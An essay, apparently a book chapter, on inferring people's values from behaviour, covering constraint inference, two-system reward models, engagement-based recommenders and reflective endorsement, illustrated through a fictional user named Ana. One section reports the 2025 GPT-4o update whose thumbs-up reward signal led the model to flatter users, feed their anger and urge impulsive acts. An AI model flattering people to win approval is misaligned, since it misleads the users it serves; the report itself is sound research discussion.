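Suppose Ana has a few free minutes each evening. Opening the clinic's email would be worth 3 to her, answering a friend 2, and reading a circular 0. She answers the friend every time. With no constraints and β = 1, she would be expected to do so on 26 per cent of evenings. Forbidding the circular raises the figure to 27 per cent, while forbidding the clinic's email raises it to 88 per cent. The method therefore infers that opening the clinic's email is forbidden.

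If the email would be worth 6 to her instead of 3, the unconstrained model would have her answer the friend on only 2 per cent of evenings, and adding the ban would improve the model much more. So the more good the letters would do her, the more strongly the method infers a rule against opening them. This inference is reasonable when an expert driver avoids an apparently faster road, because something is probably wrong with the road, but it is wrong when someone's fear is doing her great harm.

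Forbidding the circular as well would raise the figure from 88 to 100 per cent. Scobee and Sastry point out that without some limit, the best explanation always forbids everything the person was not seen to do. They add one constraint at a time and stop when the improvement becomes small. When they tested the method on 16 volunteers walking round an obstacle on the floor, it detected the obstacle but also marked three empty squares as forbidden. The method also requires that nobody in the record breaks the rule, so it could not infer a ban on opening letters if Ana had opened even one.

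Later methods make the same basic inference in more complicated settings. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) starts from Scobee and Sastry's approach, and Liu and colleagues describe a later step in which a neural network estimates how likely each action is to be allowed. In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) use a learned model of a robot's surroundings to simulate behaviour close to an expert's. If the simulated behaviour would have earned more reward than the expert's, their method treats it as evidence of a constraint. The robot doesn't have to break rules to discover them, but the method still assumes the expert was close to optimal.

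Whether a learner infers a penalty or a ban matters when conditions change. Liu and colleagues give an example with two paths, worth 10 and 9, in which experts always take the second. A learner could conclude that the first path is forbidden or that it carries a penalty of 1.5, which would make it worth 8.5. Both conclusions fit the experts' behaviour, but they lead to different choices if the second path's value drops to 8. A learner that inferred the penalty would then take the first path, while one that inferred the ban would still avoid it.

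Choosing an explanation by how probable it makes the record, and by that alone, is biased towards bans. A ban gives every refusal a probability of 1, whereas a finite penalty always leaves some chance of acceptance, so this method selects a ban for anything a person has never done.

### Bans and small risks

Most acts only risk causing harm, which is a problem for absolute bans. If a harm carries a finite penalty of 60, an act with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing it has an expected penalty of 0.06, and a modest benefit can justify the act. A ban works like an infinite penalty, and any chance of an infinite penalty outweighs every finite benefit. A ban on any risk of harming someone would forbid driving to the shops, cooking for guests and prescribing almost any medicine. Staying at home can also put someone at risk, so the ban might sometimes permit nothing.

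One response is to ban only risks above some limit. The soft constraints that Liu and colleagues describe work this way, allowing very harmful outcomes as long as the expected total stays below a threshold. But Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, argue that such limits treat combinations of acts inconsistently. If the limit is a 1 per cent chance of harm per act, two acts with a 0.6 per cent chance each are both allowed, yet doing both carries a risk of about 1.2 per cent. Applying the limit to a person's total risk avoids this, but then someone who has driven a lot this year may have to stop driving. And whoever sets the limit has to decide how much risk the benefits of driving are worth, which is the kind of weighing the ban was supposed to exclude.

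### Why some aversions deserve to be constraints

Many people believe that some acts are wrong even when they would do more good than harm. Sunstein's *Is Deontology a Heuristic* gives the examples of torturing someone for information that would save lives and throwing someone in front of a train to save others. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick called such prohibitions side constraints. They restrict how a person may pursue any goal, and are not another goal to weigh. Nozick's reason was that people are not resources for others to use.

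A finite cost can't represent the belief that an act is wrong whatever the benefit. Suppose Ana has always refused to lie about a colleague, and her assistant records this as a cost of 60. If a lie would win her a promotion worth 200, the assistant would write it for her. She might be horrified, even if a cost of 60 accurately described her past choices, when the temptations were small. If the assistant wrongly infers a ban, Ana loses a net benefit of 140 and can correct the error by telling it to go ahead, but if it wrongly infers a cost, it may already have done something to the colleague that she would never have allowed. The assistant therefore has good reason to stop and ask when the benefit is larger than any she has turned down.

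Crockett also argues on practical grounds that holding back is often sensible when an action's results are uncertain, and that rules against harmful acts help keep people out of trouble. On this view, an aversion can be worth following even if a person who could foresee everything would sometimes ignore it.

Fear may be especially useful while someone is still learning. Suppose an action usually yields a reward of 1 but brings a loss of 100 one time in 50, so that on average it loses about 1. A person who tries it 20 times has a 67 per cent chance of seeing no harm, in which case their cached value for the action would be positive and they would keep doing it. An inborn or inherited fear could protect them from a danger they have not yet experienced, which is close to Cushman's later argument that instincts carry information.

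*Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision making*, by Mahajan, Seymour and colleagues, uses simulations to study this kind of protection. When a method combines rewards and punishments into one total, later gains can cancel out early injuries. In the simulations, keeping a separate fear signal made learning safer, and it worked best when fear had more influence under uncertainty and less as the learner gained experience. A simple experiment in which people approached or withdrew gave the model some support. Dayan and colleagues similarly argued in 2006 that evolved responses deserve a high weight at first, which experience might then reduce.

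This supports a temporary constraint better than a permanent one. A fear that is useful at first can become harmful once the person knows which dangers are real. It may also not fade by itself, because avoidance preserves it, just as avoidance preserves Ana's low opinion of novels. In the button-pressing studies, the threat of a loss still interfered after long training.

### Why other aversions do not

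Phobias are the clearest case against treating every aversion as a constraint. Many people with phobias know that the danger is small, wish the fear would go away and seek treatment for it. Someone who wants to be rid of a fear of flying may still turn down every trip, including one to a sister's wedding. Those choices would suggest that the person's values forbid flying or weigh very heavily against it. An assistant that protected the fear on that basis would be working against what the person wants.

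Disgust is a harder case because people often endorse it. Cushman notes that people condemn consensual incest between adult siblings, and often continue to do so even when they accept that nobody was harmed. He cites work by Lieberman and Lobel showing that this condemnation stems from people's own aversion to incest. If so, an aversion that helps people run their own lives can also lead them to object to what others do. Even if Ana's disgust should be respected as a limit on her own conduct, her assistant isn't justified in applying it to anyone else.

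The best-known evidence comes from a study by Jonathan Haidt and colleagues about Julie and Mark, a fictional brother and sister. They sleep together once, use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most participants said it was wrong. When an interviewer pointed out that the story ruled out the harms they mentioned, many stuck to their verdict while admitting they could not explain it. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding and took it as evidence that feelings produce such judgements and that people look for reasons afterwards.

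Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) disputed this in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*. They found that many participants did not believe the story's assurance that no harm would follow, and that others thought incest was wrong in itself. Once the researchers excluded these people, little dumbfounding remained. McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2020) replied in *Reasons or rationalizations* that people may agree with a reason offered to them even though it played no part in their judgement. When they excluded only participants who had also stated the reason themselves, they found dumbfounding again.

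The dispute affects how an assistant should interpret disgust. A participant who doubts that the siblings will be unharmed is treating the aversion as evidence of danger, so good evidence of safety should count against the aversion. A participant who thinks incest is wrong in itself is stating a constraint. A truly dumbfounded participant has a strong reaction that no fact about harm would change and no principle supports, so there is less reason to treat it as a constraint. The studies suggest that an assistant would meet all three kinds of people, though estimates of how common the third kind is differ between studies.

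In *Beyond point-and-shoot morality*, the philosopher and psychologist Joshua Greene (2014) makes a more general case for distrusting such reactions. He argues that moral psychology favours some forms of consequentialism, the view that the rightness of acts depends on their results. He compares automatic moral reactions to a camera's automatic settings, which work well in the conditions their makers had in mind. Evolution, culture and personal experience shaped people's reactions, so it would be surprising if they were reliable for new problems. He also points out that the reactions respond to things that seem morally irrelevant, such as whether a person pushes the victim by hand or uses a switch.

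Selim Berker had already replied to earlier versions of this argument in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009). He argued that experiments can show that physical force affects people's judgements, but can't show that it shouldn't. In Berker's view, Greene has to get that premise from moral reflection, and once he has it, the brain scans add nothing. Berker also objected that evolution shaped the intuitions behind consequentialism too, so an evolutionary origin can't discredit only one side.

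Berker is right that the experiments cannot supply the moral premise, which is Armstrong and Mindermann's point in another form. But the experiments can still matter to someone who already accepts that premise. Most people who reject racial bias would want to know if a jury's verdict had depended on the defendant's race, and they might not have discovered this by reflection. Similarly, someone who thinks physical contact is irrelevant has reason to re-examine a refusal that turns out to depend on it. Someone who thinks contact matters can accept every experimental result and keep the constraint. Greene's argument is therefore more useful for finding aversions that a person might want to reconsider than for dismissing aversions in general.

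### Ana's unopened letters

Suppose one clinic letter in ten asks Ana to do something important, such as book a scan, and that acting on it in time would be worth 60 to her. Opening a letter is then worth 6 on average. If the dread of opening it makes her worse off by 2, she would still gain 4 by reading it.

If her assistant treats the aversion as a constraint, it will keep the letters out of sight. After 20 letters, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one mattered. Her expected loss is 80, and the assistant would not notice, because it does not weigh a constraint against losses. Hiding the letters would also take away her chances to open one and find it harmless. The record would then contain only avoidance, which would count as further support for the ban under the methods for inferring constraints.

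Ana's aversion to opening the letter also differs from a refusal to push someone in front of a trolley. Refusing to push prevents a death, but leaving the letter closed doesn't prevent an illness and may let one get worse. Her reaction might even be well founded, since she may have noticed a symptom or remember that the last letter brought bad news. If so, it is evidence that something is wrong, which makes reading the letter more important. Before treating any aversion as protective, an assistant should check whether avoiding the thing makes the feared outcome less likely.

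The dread is still unpleasant, so the assistant should count it against opening a letter and can try to reduce it. With her permission, it could read each letter and tell her only what she needs to do and by when. If that reduced the dread from 2 to 0.5, she would gain 5.5 per letter instead of 4. It could also choose a quiet evening for the letters rather than a crowded train, or suggest that she open them with her friend. If she opens them readily with her friend, she doesn't regard opening them as forbidden.

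Ana said on Sunday that she wants to look after her health, which is some reason to go further and treat the fear as an obstacle. But she did not say that she wants help with the fear, and the assistant can ask her before trying to change it. Some people decide that they do not want to know whether they will develop an untreatable disease. If Ana had told the clinic this about one particular test, her assistant should keep that result from her, even if it expected her to feel better for knowing, but it should still tell her about the scan.

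## What follows if the deliberative system's reward is taken as the person's values?

An assistant that works around Ana's fear of the letters because of what she said on Sunday is already letting one learning system overrule another. A designer could make this a general rule, so that the assistant would treat the deliberative system's reward as Ana's values and her habits, cravings and dread as obstacles. In *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, Peysakhovich (2019) gave an early formal account of how reward inference would change under such a rule.

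System 1 is a popular name for fast, automatic thinking, and system 2 for slow, deliberate thinking. System 1 includes both habits and the pull of tempting things, which the three-system division separates.

### A doughnut today, kale the day after tomorrow

Suppose someone on a diet is choosing between a doughnut and a kale smoothie. The automatic system's reward is 1 for the doughnut and 0 for the kale, while the deliberative system's is −1 for the doughnut and 1 for the kale. The deliberative system makes the final choice, but going against the automatic system takes self-control, which has a cost:

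value of an option = r₂(option) − ψ × (r₁(best) − r₁(option))

Here r₁ is the automatic reward, r₂ is the deliberative reward, r₁(best) is the highest automatic reward available, and ψ sets how much self-control lowers an option's value. The doughnut needs no self-control, so its value is −1. The kale's value is 1 − ψ, so the person chooses it only if ψ is at most 2. At ψ = 5, the kale's value is −4, so the person eats the doughnut.

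Ordering in advance changes the choice because the automatic system discounts the future more steeply. If its discount factor is γ₁ per step and the deliberative system's is γ₂, the person orders kale for the next step when ψ is at most 2γ₂/γ₁. Extending this to a snack that arrives k steps later gives

ψ ≤ 2 × (γ₂/γ₁)ᵏ

With γ₁ = 0.6 and γ₂ = 0.99, the limit is 2 for a snack now, 3.3 for one step ahead and 5.4 for two. If each step is a day, a person with ψ = 5 picks the doughnut for today and tomorrow but kale for the day after. Someone with one reward function and one discount factor would never switch like this, because delaying both snacks by the same amount of time shrinks their values in the same proportion.

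Under the formula, at ψ = 5, eating the doughnut is worth −1 and resisting it is worth −4. If nobody offers a doughnut, the kale is worth 1, because there is nothing to resist. So if the effort of self-control counts as a real loss, an assistant can help by keeping the doughnut out of sight, but urging the person to resist it would leave them worse off than eating it.

### What ordinary inference concludes

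Peysakhovich then simulated a person on a grid with a doughnut on one square and kale on another. The person moves one square at a time, and reaching either snack ends the walk. The model has two versions. In the "sophisticated" version, the automatic system correctly predicts the person's later moves, while in the "naive" version it predicts that its own preferences will determine every move from the next one on.

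In the sophisticated version, someone who would turn back at the door of a doughnut shop anyway needs no self-control to turn back earlier, at the corner, because they would not have got a doughnut. In the naive version, they do need self-control. On the grid, both versions of the person walk round the doughnut to reach the kale, but the sophisticated one passes one step from the doughnut, while the naive one stays much further away.

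Peysakhovich generated 50 walks from every starting square and gave each inference method the true discount factors. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning inferred that the person likes doughnuts. People who start close to the doughnut eat it, and because this method allows only one reward function, it can explain that behaviour only by making the doughnut rewarding. An assistant using that result would offer a doughnut rather than nothing, which makes the person worse off by 1, measured by the deliberative reward.

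The two-system methods did better when they assumed the right version, inferring that only the automatic system likes doughnuts. When the versions did not match, the sophisticated method still got the order of preferences right on the naive person's walks, but the naive method went wrong on the sophisticated person's walks, much as ordinary inference had. The naive version was therefore the riskier one to assume on this small grid. Peysakhovich finds it more plausible as psychology, though no experiment has settled the question.

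### Swapping the labels

In the sophisticated version, the person maximises the deliberative value V₂ minus the cost of self-control, ψ × (V₁* − V₁). V₁ is the automatic value of what the person does, and V₁* is the most it could have been. Since V₁* is the same whatever the person does, it drops out of the choice, and the person acts to maximise

V₂ + ψV₁

Dividing by ψ changes no choice, so the same person also maximises

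V₁ + V₂/ψ

The second formula describes someone whose own values are V₁ and who finds it unpleasant to go against V₂. With ψ = 5, this person loves doughnuts and feels a fifth of a unit of guilt for every unit by which they fall short of the diet. For a snack now, the doughnut totals 4 and the kale 1 on the first reading, while the doughnut totals 0.8 and the kale 0.2 on the second. Both readings predict a doughnut today and kale the day after tomorrow. The assistant should hide the doughnuts if the first reading is right, but if the second is right, it should help the person stop worrying about a diet they may have picked up from a magazine.

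An observer who knows the discount factors can use choices at different delays to split the doughnut's lead over the kale into a part that fades quickly and favours the doughnut, and a part that lasts and favours the kale. The lead is 5 × 0.6ᵏ − 2 × 0.99ᵏ, which is 3 for a snack now, about 1 for the next step and slightly below 0 for the step after. But the split doesn't show that the lasting part represents the person's values. The observer also can't separate ψ from r₁, because only their product affects behaviour. A strong craving that is easy to resist therefore looks the same as a weak one that is hard to resist.

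The two systems are less symmetrical in the naive version, because only the automatic system has mistaken expectations, and an observer might find out which system is mistaken. But the observer would only learn which system forecasts badly. We can use the model to judge whether an intervention helps only if we assume, in Peysakhovich's words, that "system 2 utility is an individual's true utility". This is the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann showed cannot be inferred from behaviour.

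Peysakhovich offers a reason why the two rewards might differ. A system that learns from experience quickly learns that doughnuts are delicious, but the harm to the diet comes too late for it to register. This is a good reason to prefer deliberation about doughnuts, but it fits the one-reward view better than the model's two separate rewards. On the one-reward view, the automatic system would be leaving out a late consequence, and deliberation is not always the more accurate system.

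### When a longer visit is a worse one

Social media companies face the same problem with far more data. They choose what to show people largely by predicting engagement (clicks, replies and time spent). Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare this to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after seeing a guest empty it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may have hoped someone would take the bowl away.

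In their model, a user scrolls through a series of items. After each item, there is a probability q that the deliberative system still gets something out of continuing. While it does, each item is worth v on average, and the time it takes is worth W. There is also a probability p that an item appeals to the automatic system, in which case the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's "moreishness". The average session has

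1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p) items

and its value to the user is

(v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

The first part of each formula covers the items the user wanted, and the second part covers the scrolling after that, when the user gains nothing and loses time. If the total value would be negative, the user stays away. The table uses invented numbers, with v = 2 and W = 1.

| Content | q | p | Items per session | Value to the user |
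|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Very moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| As moreish as the user will accept | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

A session of ten items can be worth 10 to the user or nothing, and a company that sees only the session's length can't tell which. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a company can change only how moreish its content is, the setting that produces the longest sessions gives the user exactly zero value. If the content were slightly more moreish, the user would quit. As moreishness rose, the company would see engagement climb steadily and then collapse, even if it only wanted to please its users.

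Moreish content isn't always bad in the model. Suppose making items more moreish also makes them better, so that v rises by 0.8 times p. The value of a session then rises from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls. Sessions keep getting longer until p reaches about 0.9, where the value is again zero.

These conclusions depend on counting only what the deliberative system gets. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that one could describe the user as having two inconsistent sets of preferences, but they choose to treat the long-run set as the real one. The extra items have positive value for the automatic system, which is why the user keeps scrolling. If a designer valued this enjoyment at 1.5 per item, each extra item would be a gain of 0.5 instead of a loss of 1.

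In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) use the term "inversion problem" for the general difficulty that arises when a program predicts behaviour but its designers want to know about a mental state behind it. They imagine a smart pantry that learns what its owner eats. It always restocks the milk, but it also replaces the small bags of Doritos, which the owner had bought as a compromise, with bigger and bigger ones. Improving its predictions would only make it more effective at doing this.

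The other main example in *The Inversion Problem* is a program trained on radiologists' diagnoses. Radiologists' errors may be as much as 25 per cent more common at the end of a shift, and a program that copies their diagnoses copies those errors too. But whether a diagnosis is right depends on whether the patient has the disease, even if doctors find that hard to establish, while no comparable fact determines the right number of Doritos to eat. The paper also accepts that practised automatic responses can be better than deliberate ones, so solving an inversion problem doesn't always mean favouring the deliberate response.

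### Limits that people set in advance

Having people choose a day ahead is one way to find out what they want when temptation is further off. In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) describe an experiment they ran in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults, who installed an app that recorded their phone use. The researchers tracked Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

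Some participants got a tool for setting daily time limits on each app. A new limit took effect only the next day, and people usually could not override it immediately. The tool was optional, but 89 per cent used it, and the group's average app use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over 12 weeks. Participants were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. Someone with a single, stable set of preferences would have no reason to pay for it, since they could put the phone down.

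Another group earned $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use. They cut it by 56 minutes a day while the payments lasted. Six weeks after the payments stopped, they still used the apps 12 minutes a day less than the comparison group, which suggests that part of their earlier use had been habit.

Allcott and colleagues put these results into an economic model and estimate that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for 31 per cent of use, or 48 minutes a day. If what people want is what they would choose for themselves in advance, they want the other 69 per cent. These problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent.

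The result is weaker if the standard is well-being. The payments raised participants' reported well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, and the limits raised it by 0.04, which could have been chance. People found it easier to concentrate, but neither treatment had a clear effect on happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. The researchers measured these effects after at most six weeks of reduced use, so larger benefits might take longer to appear. Allcott and colleagues also stress that people can overuse a platform and still benefit from it overall. They put the cost of self-control problems at about $20 billion a year across the United States, while estimates of what a single platform is worth to its users range from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year.

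The 31 per cent should be treated as approximate, because the participants were volunteers recruited through Facebook advertisements, and reweighting the sample to resemble the country raises the figure. The surveys also guided people through setting limits that matched the amount of use they had called ideal, and the tool alone would probably have had less effect. *Digital Addiction* (2021), the experiment's original report, found signs that people overlook how habits form and are only partly aware of their self-control problems, so a limit set on a calm evening may rest on a poor forecast of the next day.

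### Return visits and ratings

Few people set limits, so a company might look for evidence in behaviour it already records. *System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024) proposes using return visits. The idea is that a useful session raises the chance of a return visit for a long time afterwards, whereas a merely gripping one raises it only briefly.

In Agarwal and colleagues' model, each session raises the rate of future visits in two ways, and both effects fade exponentially. In most of the simulations, the fast effect fades at a rate of 4 and the slow one at a rate of 1, so after one unit of time, 2 per cent of the fast effect remains, compared with 37 per cent of the slow one. They prove that enough data can separate the two effects if they fade at different rates and what the platform shows meets certain conditions. They then treat whatever produces the slow effect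 as the user's utility, and recommend items that score highly on it.

In simulations, this approach achieved the highest possible utility. Recommending by a mixture of the two effects achieved only about half as much once the effects were even slightly opposed. When the two effects faded at the same rate, the method could no longer separate the user's tastes. The model generated all the data, so the results show that the mathematics works, but not that people return to what is good for them.

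Allcott and colleagues found that three weeks of reduced use still affected behaviour six weeks later, apparently through habit. A habit that lasts this long could look like the slow effect, and the method would then count it as utility. Agarwal and colleagues say they do not model long-term addiction. They expect return visits to be, on average, a better guide than engagement, and cite evidence that people tend to stay with services they find useful. Applied to someone like Ana, who has opened the same app on the same train for years, the method would probably indicate that the app serves her well.

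Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, use ratings instead. They give each item two scores, "enrichment" for the good it does the user and "temptation" for its immediate appeal. A user's choice depends on a weighted average of the two, and so does the user's later rating. They assume that ratings put more weight on enrichment than choices do, because rating involves more reflection.

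They also point out that recommending good things is useless if nobody consumes them. One of them ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, which lasts nearly four hours, from a DVD rental service, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight, where there was little else to do.

Suppose Ana gives enrichment a weight of 0.4 and temptation a weight of 0.6 when she chooses. A demanding novel scores 8 for enrichment and 1 for temptation, for a total of 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 1 = 3.8. A detective story with scores of 5 and 6 totals 5.6, and the news app with scores of 1 and 7 totals 4.6. If the assistant offers the demanding novel, she opens the app instead and gets an enrichment of 1. If it offers the detective story, she reads it and gets 5. The detective story is therefore the best recommendation, although the novel would do her more good if she read it.

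Anwar and colleagues report that their method did better than the alternatives in simulations and on film ratings from the MovieLens website. But as in Peysakhovich's model, which score counts as the person's real interest depends on an assumption. If we swap the two scores for every item and also swap their weights, every choice and rating stays the same. Only the assumption that ratings lean further towards enrichment than choices do rules out the swapped version.

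### Asking about each post

Companies can also ask people directly. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each of 806 users, and the ten latest tweets from accounts that user followed. The researchers asked users whether they wanted to see tweets like each of these.

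Overall, users liked the engagement-based selection slightly more than the latest tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they liked its political tweets less, by 0.18 standard deviations, and those tweets were much angrier. Twitter's own experiments had found that the engagement-based ranking kept people on the site longer, so for politics, time spent and stated preference conflicted.

Milli and colleagues then reordered the same tweets by what users said they wanted. The new selection was less angry and less partisan, mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the user's own side fell, but hostility towards the other side stayed about the same, so these users' considered answers were also biased, in favour of their own side.

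*The Inversion Problem* describes a Facebook audit that found a different result. Facebook's main feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower in the United States, and posts by friends of another religion lower in India, although users said they valued those posts just as much. The friend-suggestion feature, where people choose more deliberately, did not show this pattern, and time pressure increased the bias in a laboratory version. Deliberation seems to remove some biases that people would disown, such as racial bias, but may keep political biases that they endorse. Milli and colleagues caution that they had only about 20 tweets per user to reorder, half of them chosen for engagement, and that users might welcome civil tweets from the other political side.

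The researchers also tried breaking ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile one. This greatly reduced hostility towards the other side without showing users more tweets from their own. But the preference for less hostility came from the researchers, so although it may be a good one, it is not an inference about what each user values.

Even when people say what they want, they do so much less often than they click. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that fast reactions dominate the data because they are frequent and easy to predict, and calls for companies to collect reflective preferences through surveys. Ana might tap on the news 200 times in a month and mention novels once, so a method that gives every observation equal weight will learn mostly from her taps.

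### A thumbs-up for flattery

Collecting explicit ratings from millions of users does not necessarily avoid the problem. Developers train chat assistants partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals to score each answer. In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days.

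OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says this signal and other changes together probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. Before the launch, a small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI acted on the users' response and later called this the wrong decision. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give long-term satisfaction more weight.

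A thumbs-up is an explicit judgement, but people can give it in a second, while they are still enjoying a flattering reply. Ratings may well be more reflective than clicks, as Anwar and colleagues assume, but they may still differ greatly from what the same people would say a week later. Measuring satisfaction over a longer period would help, though flattery could also score well if the measure is whether users come back.

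The ratings may not be the main cause of flattery, however. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traced flattery through every saved stage of training for models whose developers publish the whole process. Most of it appeared while the models were learning to predict ordinary text and then to imitate selected example answers, before any training on people's preferences between answers. OpenAI's model is different, and its update changed several things at once, so the two accounts could both be right if the ratings amplified a tendency that was already there. In that case, more thoughtful ratings would remove only part of the problem, and developers would also have to examine the text and examples they train on.

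### Ana sets a limit

Suppose Ana's assistant takes her deliberative reward as her values. It still has to choose how to measure that reward, and it could easily get several answers from her behaviour. She comes back to the news app every morning. She gives most of the articles a thumbs-up as she finishes them. When asked on the station platform at the end of the journey, she says about half were worth reading. On Sunday evening, she sets a ten-minute limit on the app for a thirty-minute journey.

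The limit is the best place to start, because she sets it when she isn't on the train, it takes effect later, and it concerns the decision the assistant has to make. It also lets her read some news, which the experiment by Allcott and colleagues suggests most people would want. When the limit runs out, the assistant could have a detective story open on her screen for the other twenty minutes. If it instead reminded her, while the headlines were still in front of her, that she had meant to be reading something else, it would rely on her willpower, which is the costly option in Peysakhovich's model.

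The limit could still be wrong. Ana may have forgotten on Sunday that she needs the news for her Tuesday meeting, or chosen ten minutes because it sounded respectable. The assistant can ask her the following Sunday, when she knows how the week went and the app is again out of reach. The rule requires the assistant to accept it as a correction if she then raises the limit to twenty minutes, but to refuse if she asks for more time only when she is on the train and the ten minutes are up. It must refuse even on a morning when she is exhausted and has a good reason for wanting the distraction.

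## Does reflection deserve the final say?

When Ana's assistant refuses her extra minutes on the news app, it follows a rule much like one Luke Muehlhauser proposed in 2012, in the LessWrong post with the poisoned cheese. Muehlhauser suggested that people's deliberative system may contain a "hidden" utility function, meaning a consistent numerical ranking of outcomes. It would stay hidden because the habitual and Pavlovian systems also influence behaviour. He called those two "dumb systems" that evolved because they needed little computation and that roughly approximate what planning would achieve. He thought that, on reflection, he might accept an extrapolation of the deliberative system's preferences as his values and reject the outputs of the other two.

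Muehlhauser had in mind Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a powerful AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly, which Yudkowsky called coherent extrapolated volition. The proposal would be easier to carry out if each person had one consistent set of preferences to start from. Muehlhauser's post at first quoted Yudkowsky as comparing the discovery of such a set to an enormous gift basket. Yudkowsky objected that he had not said this, and that he was suspicious of the idea because it was so convenient. He expected someone to announce later that love and friendship "were actually in the other two". Muehlhauser corrected the post and added the warning.

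The warning is plausible. A parent often gets out of bed for a crying baby before thinking about why the baby matters, and much of the warmth between old friends is automatic. An assistant that counted only the deliberative system might include a person's career plans among their values but leave out the people the career was meant to support. Readers of the post added that evolution selected only for the systems' combined effect, so there is little reason to expect any one of them to be reliable alone.

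### Planning and endorsing

Muehlhauser chose the deliberative system because he expected to endorse its preferences on reflection. But planning differs from reflective judgement, which is what a person endorses after considering the matter with enough time and information. Suppose a man spends a month plotting to get a former colleague sacked. He drafts an anonymous complaint, finds out who will read it, and rewrites it when the colleague gets a new manager. His behaviour responds to every change in what his actions would achieve, so it would pass any revaluation test. Yet when calm he may be ashamed of the plan and wish he could let the quarrel go, in which case his deliberative system is working well for an aim he rejects.

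The reverse also happens, as when a woman puts her arm round a crying friend without thinking and is afterwards glad to be someone who does that.

*Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (Frankfurt, 1971) draws this distinction with two drug addicts who have the same craving and always give in to it. One hates his addiction and wants to be moved by his desire to stay clean. The other doesn't care which desire moves him. Frankfurt calls the second man a "wanton" and points out that a wanton may still reason very well. He may plan carefully how to get the drug, but he never asks whether he wants to be moved by his desire for it. An observer therefore couldn't tell which man is the wanton from evidence that both of them plan.

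Yudkowsky's warning is therefore a stronger objection to trusting only what the deliberative system computes than to trusting reflective judgement, because a person can, on reflection, endorse a love that nobody planned.

### What a person would stand by

In *Free Agency* (1975), the philosopher Gary Watson gave an influential argument for treating endorsement as the mark of a value. He distinguished how strongly people desire something from how much they value it. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with his racket, even though he places no value on the injury, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh.

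The difference may not show in behaviour. Watson compares two men who both abstain from sex. One thinks sex is worth having but expects a celibate life to be more fulfilling. The other thinks his desires are the work of the devil. Only the first man thinks he is giving up something of value. Their choices could be identical, so a method that inferred the same reward function for both would be wrong about at least one.

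Watson defines a person's values as the ends and principles that the person, in a cool moment and without self-deception, would describe as "definitive of the good, fulfilling, and defensible life". He admits that few people have a worked-out plan of life, but thinks that everyone has some long-term aims and principles they are willing to defend. These have authority because people judge everything else by them. A person can disown a craving completely, but can disown one of their values only by relying on other values, and cannot disown all of them at once and still have a point of view.

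An assistant that accepted this account would ask Ana, at a calm moment, what she thinks makes a life go well and which of her aims she would defend. It would also consider her behaviour, because Watson holds that something that never inclines a person to act, even in suitable circumstances, is not one of their values. Ana's claim to value novels passes this test, since she usually reads one on Sundays. Failing to act in bad circumstances is much weaker evidence against a value. In Smith, Lewis and Johnston (1989), *Dispositional Theories of Value*, Michael Smith discusses Michael Stocker's observation that people who are tired, ill or in despair can see clearly that something is good and still feel no desire to pursue it. Ana's unopened letters might show only that she is exhausted when they arrive.

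Watson thinks people can still value their appetites after reflecting on them. He imagines a world in which tasteless capsules provide all nourishment and nobody feels hungry. Most people would think they had lost something, because they value being hungry and then eating, even though hunger doesn't depend on their judgement. This partly answers Yudkowsky's worry. Friendship may depend on feelings that arise without deliberation, but a person may judge on reflection that life would be worse without those feelings.

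On Frankfurt's account, the assistant would instead ask Ana which of her desires she wants to be moved by. She might reply that she wants curiosity rather than boredom to decide what she reads. The wording of the question matters because people can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt describes a doctor who wants to crave the drug his patients are addicted to, so that he can understand them, but doesn't want to take it. An assistant would be badly mistaken to treat his wish for the craving as a reason to supply the drug.

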